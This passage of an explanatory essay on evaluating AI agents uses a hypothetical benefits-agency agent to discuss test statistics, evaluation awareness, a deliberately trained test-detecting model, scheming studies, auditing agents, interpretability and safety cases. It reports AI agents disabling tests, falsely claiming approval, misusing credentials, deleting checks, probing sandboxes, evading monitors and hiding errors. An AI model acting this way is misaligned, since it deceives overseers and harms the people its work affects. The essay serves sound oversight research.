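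A second experiment is closer to the agency's problem, because nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave the model different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Where no instructions in the small sample had made the model favour the bad answer, they forecast how often instructions in the larger set would do so. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

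This method would let the agency test the agent on far fewer letters. It could run the agent 500 times on each of 2,200 letters. A clerk would work out the right answer to each letter once, which would take about 180 hours at five minutes a letter. Software would then compare every run with that answer. Extending the result to 2.2 million letters means extrapolating by a factor of 1,000, about as far as Jones and colleagues tested.

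The forecast could help the agency decide whether to continue, but it would be too rough to show that the agent stays within the limit. If it were off by a factor of ten, the agency could expect one grave error a year and get ten. The method also assumes that test letters and future letters come from the same mix, and it depends on finding letters that the agent sometimes gets wrong. If the agent is right every time on all 2,200 letters but wrong every time on a rare kind missing from the sample, the results won't reveal the problem.

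### Making each failure less serious

The agency can also arrange its work so that it does not need such a reliable agent. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from something else, such as a separate protection system.

Suppose the agency removes the agent's permission to stop payments, so it can only send requests to a clerk. If the clerk catches 99 out of every 100 wrongful requests, the agent can make 100 of them a year and the agency will still expect only one grave error. The agent's limit becomes one wrongful request in 7,300 changes, and showing that it meets this limit takes about 22,000 clean trials. The agent handles that many changes in 11 days, so the agency could collect the trials during the first stage of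 a gradual release.

The clerk now needs testing too. By the same formula, she must catch all of about 300 planted wrongful requests to show with 95% confidence that she misses no more than one in 100. She also has to check the original letter, in case the agent has entered a wrong income. The letters that confuse the agent may also confuse her, so the planted requests should include mistakes the agent has made.

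## Whether an agent behaves in use as it did in tests

Suppose the benefits agency runs its agent on 2.2 million stored letters and finds no grave errors. The number of trials is high enough, but the agency wants to know what the agent will do to real claimants' records. To get from the test to real use, it needs four premises:

- The score measures what the agency cares about.
- The test letters resemble the letters that will arrive.
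- The agent, its instructions and its tools stay the same after the test.
- The agent treats a test letter as it would treat a real one.

If any of these is false, a perfect score may be weak evidence of how the agent will behave in use, and more trials of the same kind will not strengthen it. The agency can usually notice when its mix of letters changes or when the developer updates the model. It will find it much harder to notice that a score measures the wrong thing, or that the agent behaves differently because it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

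### Whether the score measures the right thing

An agent that never stopped any payment would get a perfect score on the test, because it would never commit a grave error as the agency defines it, but it would be useless for the job. The test therefore lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what it is supposed to measure.

Anthropic published advice on this problem in November 2026. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company wrote, "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an eval is a test of a model). Its main example is the refusal rate, a common safety measure of how often a model declines dangerous requests. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores very well on this measure but doesn't help a person in crisis. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model rejects harmless requests and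 how often it complies with harmful ones. The agency could do the same by counting the payments the agent should have stopped but didn't, and the cases it passed to a clerk without good reason.

Small choices in test design can also change the result. Ryan mentions the order of the answer options and whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. Tests with a single question miss failures that build up over a conversation, since a model may handle the first message well and the fifth badly. A fraudster could exploit this at the agency by sending five letters that each slightly change his account of his income.

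Many tests use a second AI model to grade the answers, and that grader can be wrong. Anthropic advises checking such graders against human experts. Its *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for researchers who study how AI affects its users, adds that a model should not grade itself or related models, and that researchers should read some of the transcripts themselves. It also says that the test environment should match the one the claim is about. A company making a claim about its consumer chatbot should therefore test the chatbot, not the bare model that programmers connect to.

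The same guidance suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple tests and 100 for complex conversations. Samples this size can show how a model tends to respond, but they are far too small to show that serious errors are as rare as the agency needs them to be.

### Two agents that no test can tell apart

Suppose two companies each offer the agency an agent. The steady agent always follows the rulebook. The switching agent follows it whenever a letter looks like part of a test, and otherwise treats a missing document as proof that a claim has lapsed. If something in every test letter reveals that it is a test, both agents will get the same results, and the agency will have no reason to prefer either one.

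Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem. In his setting, an evaluator gives an agent a series of inputs and records its actions. A test can produce only a finite number of different records. The agent chooses each action a with probability

π(a | h, z)

where h is everything that has happened so far in the interaction, and z is anything the agent can observe that is correlated with being tested, such as unusually tidy data. Santos-Grueiro calls an agent evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on z. This definition doesn't require the agent to think about tests at all. An agent that reads clean type well and smudged type badly would count, provided that the test letters are cleaner than real ones.

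The theorem makes three assumptions. The evaluator sees behaviour only in the finite set of tested situations, agents can base their behaviour on z, and there are two agents that behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. The probability that an agent produces a particular test record is then

P(record) = Σ_z P(z | test) × ∏_i P(input_i | earlier steps) × π(action_i | earlier steps, input_i, z)

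Σ sums over every possible signal z, and ∏ multiplies over every step i. The evaluator alone determines the probabilities of the signals and inputs. The probabilities of the actions are the same for both agents because the theorem assumes that the agents behave identically in the test. Both agents are therefore equally likely to produce any given record, so no way of scoring the records can tell the agents apart better than chance.

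The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption about the two agents. The theorem goes further than Brown and colleagues' earlier proof that no finite number of observations can certify exact alignment, because an agency that accepts a small error rate can normally get around their result with statistics. If it picks test letters at random from real ones, an agent that errs in use will err about as often in the test, so a clean test puts a limit on the error rate. This reasoning fails if the agent can tell which letters are tests. The switching agent can, so it would pass however many test letters the agency used.

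Santos-Grueiro illustrates the point with a simulation in which an agent must reach a goal on a ten-by-ten grid with a bridge and deadly lava squares. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts in real use. He imagines three agents. The first is robust and avoids the lava with or without guardrails. The second is fragile because it relies on the guardrails to steer, and it makes mistakes without them. The third tries to save steps, so it takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and a shortcut through the lava when it doesn't. All three behave safely in the tests. The last two need different fixes, but engineers can't tell from the test results which of the three they have.

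He also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and behaviour in use can diverge:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference, over all sets of actions, between the probability that the agent's actions fall in that set in a test and the probability that they do in use. I is the mutual information between the signals and whether the agent is being tested, which measures how much the agent could learn about this from the signals. If the agent can learn nothing from them, I is zero and it must behave the same way in tests and in use. Testers can therefore reduce the problem by removing clues that distinguish the two.

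Even a faint clue could cause trouble for the agency, though. Suppose that 2% of real letters have a fax header and none of the test letters do. Someone who used the header to guess which letters were real, in an equal mix of test and real letters, would be right only 51% of the time. But an agent that made a grave error on every letter with a fax header, and on no others, would pass the test and then make 14,600 grave errors a year.

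To show that a real language model can behave like the switching agent, Santos-Grueiro further trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on examples of the behaviour he wanted. He needed no harmful material or unusual training method. The resulting model, which he calls a chameleon, complied perfectly when its instructions contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when those signs were only implicit.

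Santos-Grueiro built the chameleon on purpose, so it shows that such a model is possible, not that ordinary training produces one. The theorem shows that good behaviour in tests cannot, in general, establish how an agent will behave elsewhere, but it gives no reason to think that any particular model is deceiving its testers. Santos-Grueiro says that he does not claim to detect deceptive intent, and that behavioural tests remain useful for finding failures. How much the agency should worry depends on how often real models detect that they are being tested and how they behave when they do.

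### How often models notice tests

Some of the best-known measurements come from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They built simulated situations to look for scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). As a stand-in for scheming, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, and found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

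They then trained two OpenAI models to read a set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. A few serious failures remained. OpenAI warned that the models might have improved partly because they had become better at recognising evaluations.

If training had taught o3 only to recognise tests, o3 could have reached a covert action rate of 0.4% in tests without behaving any better in real use. This would happen if it recognised 97% of the tests, behaved perfectly in those, and acted covertly 13% of the time otherwise. There is no evidence that this happened, but it cannot be ruled out from the two percentages alone. OpenAI also said it had no evidence that the models then in use could suddenly begin significantly harmful scheming.

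In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a broader behavior they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it is being tested, graded or monitored as well as about the task. This reasoning became more common in one model while OpenAI was training it to be more capable. If that is typical, developers may unintentionally produce models that notice tests.

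In a newer study, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models in a test and in real use. They tested whether the models respect warnings, then looked for comparable situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in the test and 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) summarises the result, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures.

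All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People who worry about evaluation awareness usually expect the opposite, that models will behave better when they know someone is testing them.

The model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. It succeeded in 46.1% of all attempts. The rate was 61.3% when it correctly worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because it took the warning for a trick it was supposed to ignore.

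These percentages do not prove that the guess caused the behaviour, since a model that takes warnings seriously may also be more likely to guess that a test is about warnings. OpenAI claims only that such guesses can help explain the gap. According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen also point out that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones, and that six models is a small sample.

In the study, models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI concludes that the test remained useful for comparing models. The agency could use such a test to choose between two agents, but it also has to show that the agent it chooses commits no more than one grave error a year, and it cannot do that with a ranking. The agency cannot apply a standard correction to the test score either, because the gap between test results and real use was more than three times as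 large for some models as for others, and on another test it could run in the opposite direction.

The study also found that models sometimes suspect that real work is a test. An agent that wrongly concludes that a claimant is fictional might handle her payments carelessly, and no improvement to the agency's tests would prevent that.

Newer models seem to notice tests more often. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, while scoring about the same on most alignment tests. He argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He may be right, but he assumes that noticing a test makes a model look better than it is, and in Hsu and Arnesen's study it may have made the model look worse than it is.

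Counting what models write about tests can also miss cases where a model notices a test without writing anything about it. thezvi says that GPT-6 Astra already did this. He also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A low count may therefore mean that a model rarely notices tests or that it rarely mentions the ones it does notice.

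### More realistic tests

The obvious response is to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI lists several things that give a test away, including inconsistent answers from tools, artificial data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. The agency might give its own test away by filling the database with claimants who were all born on 1 January. It would do better to copy its real records, including their errors and gaps, and change the names.

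In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model, designed for long tasks, after the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. Its engineers turned those incidents into new tests. When they improved the model's results on these tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. This suggests that improvements on tests based on real incidents carry over to real use. Such tests cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened, though, and the agency will have no incidents of its own to draw on until its agent has been working for a while.

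OpenAI warns that a new generation of models may easily tell that an environment is a test, even if it looked realistic to the previous generation. The agency would therefore have to recheck its tests whenever the developer released a new model. It could mix test letters with real ones and ask the new model to sort them. If the model sorted them well, the agency would know there were still clues to remove. It would learn less from poor sorting, because the model might have missed the clues or might not have tried very hard.

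Realism in tests also conflicts with safety. The most realistic test gives an agent real tools, which it can use to do real damage. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped running many of the tests that give models access to the internet. Testers can give the agent an imitation of the internet instead, but they have to make every page of it convincing.

### Replaying real work with a new model

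OpenAI has tried to avoid artificial tests by replaying real conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* explains the method, which Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and their colleagues call deployment simulation. They take anonymised conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off at a certain point, and have the new model write the next response. They count how often the new model misbehaves, then compare that with how often it misbehaves in real conversations after its release.

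The researchers tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from banned content to deception. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they could see any data from real use, but examined the other three models after the real results were known.

When the rate of some misbehaviour changed significantly from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Standard tests did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The method also found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator and told users it had searched the web, a problem nobody had been looking for. According to The Decoder, the simulation would have revealed this before release.

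Replay works better partly because the conversations are real. When the researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it identified standard safety tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time. The Decoder reports that replayed conversations did not reveal the test, because the model received an ordinary user request.

The agency could replay last year's letters in the same way, by restoring a copy of each claimant's record to its state on the day the letter arrived and letting the agent work on that copy. This would test the agent on the real mix of letters the agency receives, including the smudged and confusing ones.

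Replay becomes harder when an agent takes many steps. A chatbot's next response needs only the conversation so far, but an agent's next step depends on the result of its last one. Suppose the agent asks a claimant for a payslip that the clerk never requested. Nobody knows what the claimant would have sent, so the agency has to stop the replay or invent a reply. The same problem arises if the agent runs a database search that nobody ran at the time. Infobae notes that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can show a model that the situation is artificial, even when the conversation was real.

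The method also cannot measure rare failures. The 92% figure is about whether a problem grows or shrinks, but the agency needs to know how often grave errors happen. Even if the researchers had run all 1.3 million conversations on a single model and never seen a particular kind of failure, they could have claimed only that it occurs less than about once in 430,000 conversations, and the agency needs a stronger assurance than that. Last year's letters also cannot include tricks that fraudsters will invent once they learn an agent is reading their letters.

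### Watching the agent in use

Developers also watch what their models do during training and in real work. This is the only method that doesn't require simulating anything, and it reveals failures that no tester would have thought of. Infobae reports a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent treated the instruction as also covering notifications from the monitoring system, so it switched off security alerts.

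*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, set out to measure how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary use. Its examples include agents that added changes to the main version of a program without permission, and agents that falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they should not disable a program's tests, then quietly disabled them.

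Observation suits the agency's plans because it can give a fair sample of what the agent does in real use, however good the agent is at spotting tests. If the reviewer picks her 5% of cases at random after the agent has finished with them, the agent cannot tell from a letter whether she will look at it. The switching agent would therefore make the same mistakes in her sample as everywhere else. The agency would lose this advantage if it chose the cases beforehand and marked them in the database, where the agent could see the marks.

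The disadvantages are that the evidence comes slowly, since the reviewer would need 60 years to check enough changes, and that by the time she finds a grave error, the agent has already cut off somebody's payments. Her sample also covers only what has happened so far, so it can't show what the agent will do when a new kind of letter arrives.

If clerks make the actual decisions for the first months in order to protect claimants, the agent should not be able to tell this trial from full operation. If its tool returns "submitted for approval" during the trial and "payment stopped" afterwards, the wording gives the agent a clue that it is being tested.

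### Using AI agents as auditors

Random cases rarely expose unusual failures, so developers now use AI agents to search for them. HackerNoon's *Accelerating the Frontier* describes Petri, an open-source tool for doing this. A researcher briefly describes the behaviour to look for and the situation in which it might occur. An AI model acting as auditor then simulates that situation, playing the user and inventing tools and their outputs. If an approach doesn't produce the behaviour, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A separate model scores the transcripts on 36 qualities, such as deception or willingness to help with misuse.

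Developers use such auditors on one another's models as well as their own. In an assessment of OpenAI's models, Anthropic had an auditing agent produce thousands of long simulated interactions in unusual settings, more than a human team could have conducted. Anthropic's staff then worked from AI-written summaries and their own reading of the transcripts.

OpenAI gives its auditing agents large amounts of computing power. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, deleting validation checks that blocked them, and trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. Some models fabricated records without telling the user, which at the benefits agency could mean inventing a payslip that no claimant sent.

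An audit, like any deliberate search for failures, does not give an error rate. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports OpenAI's warning that the findings also depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. Because the situations are simulated, a model may also recognise them as tests.

Researchers can test auditors by giving them a model with a known fault and seeing whether they find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score its answers during training, even where those scores are wrong. They then asked four teams, who did not know about the aim, to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data discovered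 the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

Four teams and one planted aim are too few to give a success rate. The researchers also planted the aim partly through the training data, where the successful teams could look for traces of it. An accidental fault may not leave such clear traces. Still, the result fits Santos-Grueiro's theorem, because the successful teams had evidence beyond the model's behaviour. A benefits agency that rents a model over the internet is in the same position as the team that failed.

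### Looking inside the model

Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies only to evidence from behaviour. The steady agent and the switching agent give identical answers in the test, but they must differ internally, since they would act differently elsewhere. Someone who could read a model's workings might find the difference. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability attempt this by looking for patterns in the numbers a model computes and trying to discover what each pattern represents.

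Developers have begun to use these methods before they release models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its report on testing that model, lists alignment tests based on mechanistic interpretability. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, the company Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

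Reading a model's internals would be less important if testers could rely on the reasoning it writes down. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, by the newsletter writer itbb, describes a study in which researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to hide its real reasoning behind a plausible but made-up version, and it did so every time. The model was following an instruction, so this does not show that it hides its reasoning unprompted. But it does mean that testers cannot assume a model's written reasoning is what led to its action.

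In May 2026, Anthropic published a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal states into ordinary text. itbb reports that when researchers applied it to safety tests, they found a gap between what the models wrote and what was going on inside them. Testers could use such a tool to look for signs that a model has recognised a test without saying so, which they cannot detect by counting the model's written remarks.

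These translations are rough and can be wrong. If the tool produces the sentence "this letter is probably a test", a researcher still has to check that the pattern behind it affects what the model does, for example by suppressing the pattern and running the test again. If the model then starts stopping payments wrongly, this suggests that its earlier good score depended at least partly on recognising the test. But suppressing the pattern may also damage other abilities, so the model may make more mistakes because it reads letters less well.

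Proving that a model is aligned is harder than finding one suspicious pattern. Santos-Grueiro notes that researchers have not yet established how to tell an internal feature that reflects robust alignment from one that works only in the situations they examined. A pattern that seems to represent "follow the rulebook" may be active on every test letter but not on one that nobody tried. Evidence from a model's internals can therefore make one explanation of an agent's good behaviour more likely than another, but nobody can yet use it to estimate how many grave errors the agent will make per year.

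The agency can replay its old letters and review live changes with its own staff. To examine the model's internals, it would need specialists and access to the model's weights. A benefits office is unlikely to employ such specialists, and most developers of leading models do not give customers access to the weights. The agency therefore has to rely on what the developer reports about the internals or find someone independent who can check it.

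## Safety cases and the outside assessors who check them

By this stage the benefits agency may have several separate results: a trial on stored letters with no serious errors, a proof about its permission rules, a test of its clerks, and the developer's account of what it saw inside the model. Each result covers part of the risk and depends on its own assumptions. Someone still has to explain why these results together justify letting the agent work on real claims. In other industries, engineers write that explanation as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

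Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator then had to identify the dangers on its own platform and persuade the regulator that it had dealt with them. A company can obey every detailed rule and still overlook a danger that the rules' authors didn't foresee. The railway, aviation and medical device industries also use safety cases. They suit AI agents because nobody yet knows a set of rules that would make an agent safe.

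### The parts of a safety case

A safety case breaks one main claim into sub-claims that would together make it true. It lists the evidence for each sub-claim, the assumptions that evidence depends on, and any unresolved doubts. A critic can then challenge a particular step rather than the whole document.

Take the arrangement in which the agent can only send a clerk requests to stop payments. The main claim is that over the next 12 months the agent and the clerk together will wrongly stop, on average, no more than one payment. A short safety case might look like this:

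| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends at most one wrongful request per 7,300 changes | It processed 22,000 stored letters without sending one | Next year's letters resemble last year's, and the agent treats them the same way | A recession or a new kind of fraud would change the mix |
| The clerk misses at most one wrongful request in 100 (weakest step) | She caught all 300 that the agency planted | Real wrongful requests are no harder to spot than planted ones | Letters that confuse the agent may also confuse her |
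| The agent cannot stop a payment by itself | A solver found no case in which the permission rules allow it | The records system enforces the rules as written | An administrator could change a permission by mistake |

The clerk's row is the weakest because the agency will stay within its limit only if she does as well on real wrongful requests as on planted ones. If the agent sends 100 wrongful requests a year and she misses one in ten, the agency will have ten grave errors. It would also be slow to discover them, because nobody notices the wrongful requests she approves until a claimant complains. If the agent sends more wrongful requests than expected, by contrast, the clerk will notice that she is rejecting more. To check this row while the agent is working, the agency could have a second clerk reread a sample of approved requests.

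Combining the steps also lowers confidence. The agency has 95% confidence in the agent's limit and 95% in the clerk's, so there is up to a 10% chance that at least one of the two tests has passed something it shouldn't have. To be 95% confident in both together, the agency could require 97.5% confidence in each, which takes about 27,000 letters and 370 planted requests. With ten such steps at 95% each, the guaranteed confidence in the whole argument falls to 50%.

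Testing doesn't help with a danger that has no row in the table. The agent in this example can still change addresses. If it enters a wrong one, a reminder goes to the wrong house, the claimant never replies, and the clerk stops the payment because the deadline has passed. All three sub-claims can be true while this happens, so reviewers have to look for missing rows as well as weak ones.

### Four kinds of argument

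Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues gave an early account of how to write such documents for AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They were concerned with catastrophes rather than benefit payments, and they described four kinds of argument, which a developer can combine:

- Inability: the system could not cause the harm even if it tried.
- Control: the system might be able to cause the harm, but safeguards around it would prevent it.
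- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm but will reliably behave as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers that have themselves earned trust judge the system to be safe.

The agency's first row is an argument from trustworthiness, its second an argument from control, and its third an argument from inability. An argument from trustworthiness is the hardest kind to support because it depends on how the agent behaves in situations nobody tested. OpenAI says it cannot put its own models in every possible environment, so it relies on more limited tests and observations. It treats how well those carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research question.

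Arguments from inability weaken as models become more capable, and developers then need the other kinds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar shift over the life of a single model. During training, when the company is least sure that a model is aligned, it relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, closed environments that limit what the model can reach. Once staff and then customers use the model for practical work, it needs wider access, and the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. The safety argument therefore depends most on the model's trustworthiness when customers are using it.

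### What developers write in practice

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that new abilities in each generation of models make it hard to be as rigorous as the aviation and nuclear power industries.

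Many of the guidelines concern the quality of evidence. OpenAI recommends that developers track whether a model recognises when it is being tested and set thresholds that would block further work. It wants automated graders to score a model without seeing its step-by-step reasoning, since a model that earns points for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well. It also recommends storing records of agents' actions where nobody can overwrite them, and running live monitoring that can alert staff and pause a training run automatically.

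In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz outlines guidelines for approving a training run. Before the run, staff record their dissents as a "pre-mortem", an exercise in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist must approve the run, and the document must list the remaining risks. Mowshowitz thinks the full set of guidelines would greatly improve on current practice, but he doubts they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because the developer works from a list of dangers. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it.

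The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. The Indian Express notes that they do not cover use of the model inside OpenAI or by customers. OpenAI's November post describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The benefits agency would learn little from even a complete safety case for a training run, because the main claim would be that the run itself is safe.

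Besides its system cards, Anthropic publishes risk reports, which use test results and the company's safeguards to justify a judgment about how much risk remains. This makes them closer to safety cases than the system cards are. METR, an outside assessor, has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Featured Research* lists reviews of a pilot sabotage report from summer 2025, a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and part of the February 2026 risk report. In its review of the pilot report, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but disagreed with some of the reasoning, which test scores alone would not have revealed.

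A safety case also needs revision after release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company restored limited access to the model it had paused in July only after adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions and giving users more control. The agency should revisit its safety case after the first wrongful request of an unfamiliar kind.

### When the decision comes first

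The main objection to safety cases is that people tend to write them after they have decided what to conclude. A developer that has announced a release date, or an agency that has promised savings to its minister, wants the document to conclude that the system is safe. Its staff can choose favourable evidence and describe each gap as minor, and the finished document may look more convincing than the results did on their own.

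Safety cases have failed even in an industry with long experience of them. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible for the safety case had treated it as paperwork because they already assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. He thought a careful analysis would have found the danger that caused the fire.

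The usual response is to bring in independent challengers who gain nothing from a favourable answer and try to find flaws in the argument. Appointing one is not enough. In the Nimrod case, Haddon-Cave found that the project's independent adviser, QinetiQ, had approved the work without checking it properly. Challengers need access to the evidence, time to examine it and freedom to report an unwelcome result, and they need to be involved early enough to affect the decision.

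Outside reviewers of AI models have often lacked one or more of these. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, took six hours to find a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly check the final version before the release. Transformer adds that OpenAI had no obligation to act on the institute's findings. Timing is also a problem for the reviews of Anthropic's reports. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, so anyone who relied on the report in the first two months did so without them.

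OpenAI now wants developers to make part of the safety case earlier. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, made the proposal in a post of 30 November. Developers would have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. Under such a rule, failing to complete this part of the safety case would delay the project, whereas now it usually delays only the document. But the proposal depends on other companies joining, and a developer that judges its own safeguards still has an incentive to find them sufficient.

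### The assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, which it calls embedded assessors. Depending on the task, they may see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training and test data, and monitoring systems, and may talk to the staff responsible. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and guard against blind spots. The new programme lets some assessors stay longer and see more of the underlying evidence.

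Apollo Research is to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Six of its researchers will work inside the company for four months, according to thezvi. They will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not bring subversion out.
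3. Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These could serve as the sub-claims of a safety case, and they depend on one another. If monitors catch half of all attempts at subversion and models have made three, there is a one-in-eight chance that the monitors recorded none of them, so the value of a clean record depends on how reliably the monitors detect attempts. The claim about tests is difficult to support because models may recognise them. Apollo can check the claim about training more directly, by looking at which behaviour earned rewards. OpenAI has given it a reason to look. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions the company's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving notes that advised later versions to hide errors from users.

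METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed run and resources. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring of agents a second time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Such gaps would weaken every argument that relies on those tests.

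Goodfire's analysis of model internals will focus on training runs and include help with debugging. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although some of the findings will be published. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire is badly placed to judge whether repairs it helped make are good enough.

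### What the assessors may publish

Apollo plans two reports, and each will state which questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions. UA.News reports that OpenAI may also withhold material from the assessors for security, intellectual property or technical reasons.

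The rules on interviews are tighter. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may question, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Careful readers would find it useful to know that something was missing, even without knowing what, but this arrangement gives employees little reason to raise a concern that isn't documented in the records.

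These terms are better than those of a pilot in July and August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. The company told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in live use, but they had not verified this.

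METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report, of May 2026, set a useful precedent on editing. METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence. Each company could decide which of its private evidence METR might disclose, but METR kept editorial control of the report. This arrangement prevents companies from rewording the conclusions, but they can still withhold facts that would have persuaded a sceptical reader.

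### The dispute over employee-level access

In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them access like its own employees have. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. When OpenAI announced its four agreements in November, several safety researchers said the agreements fell well short of that promise.

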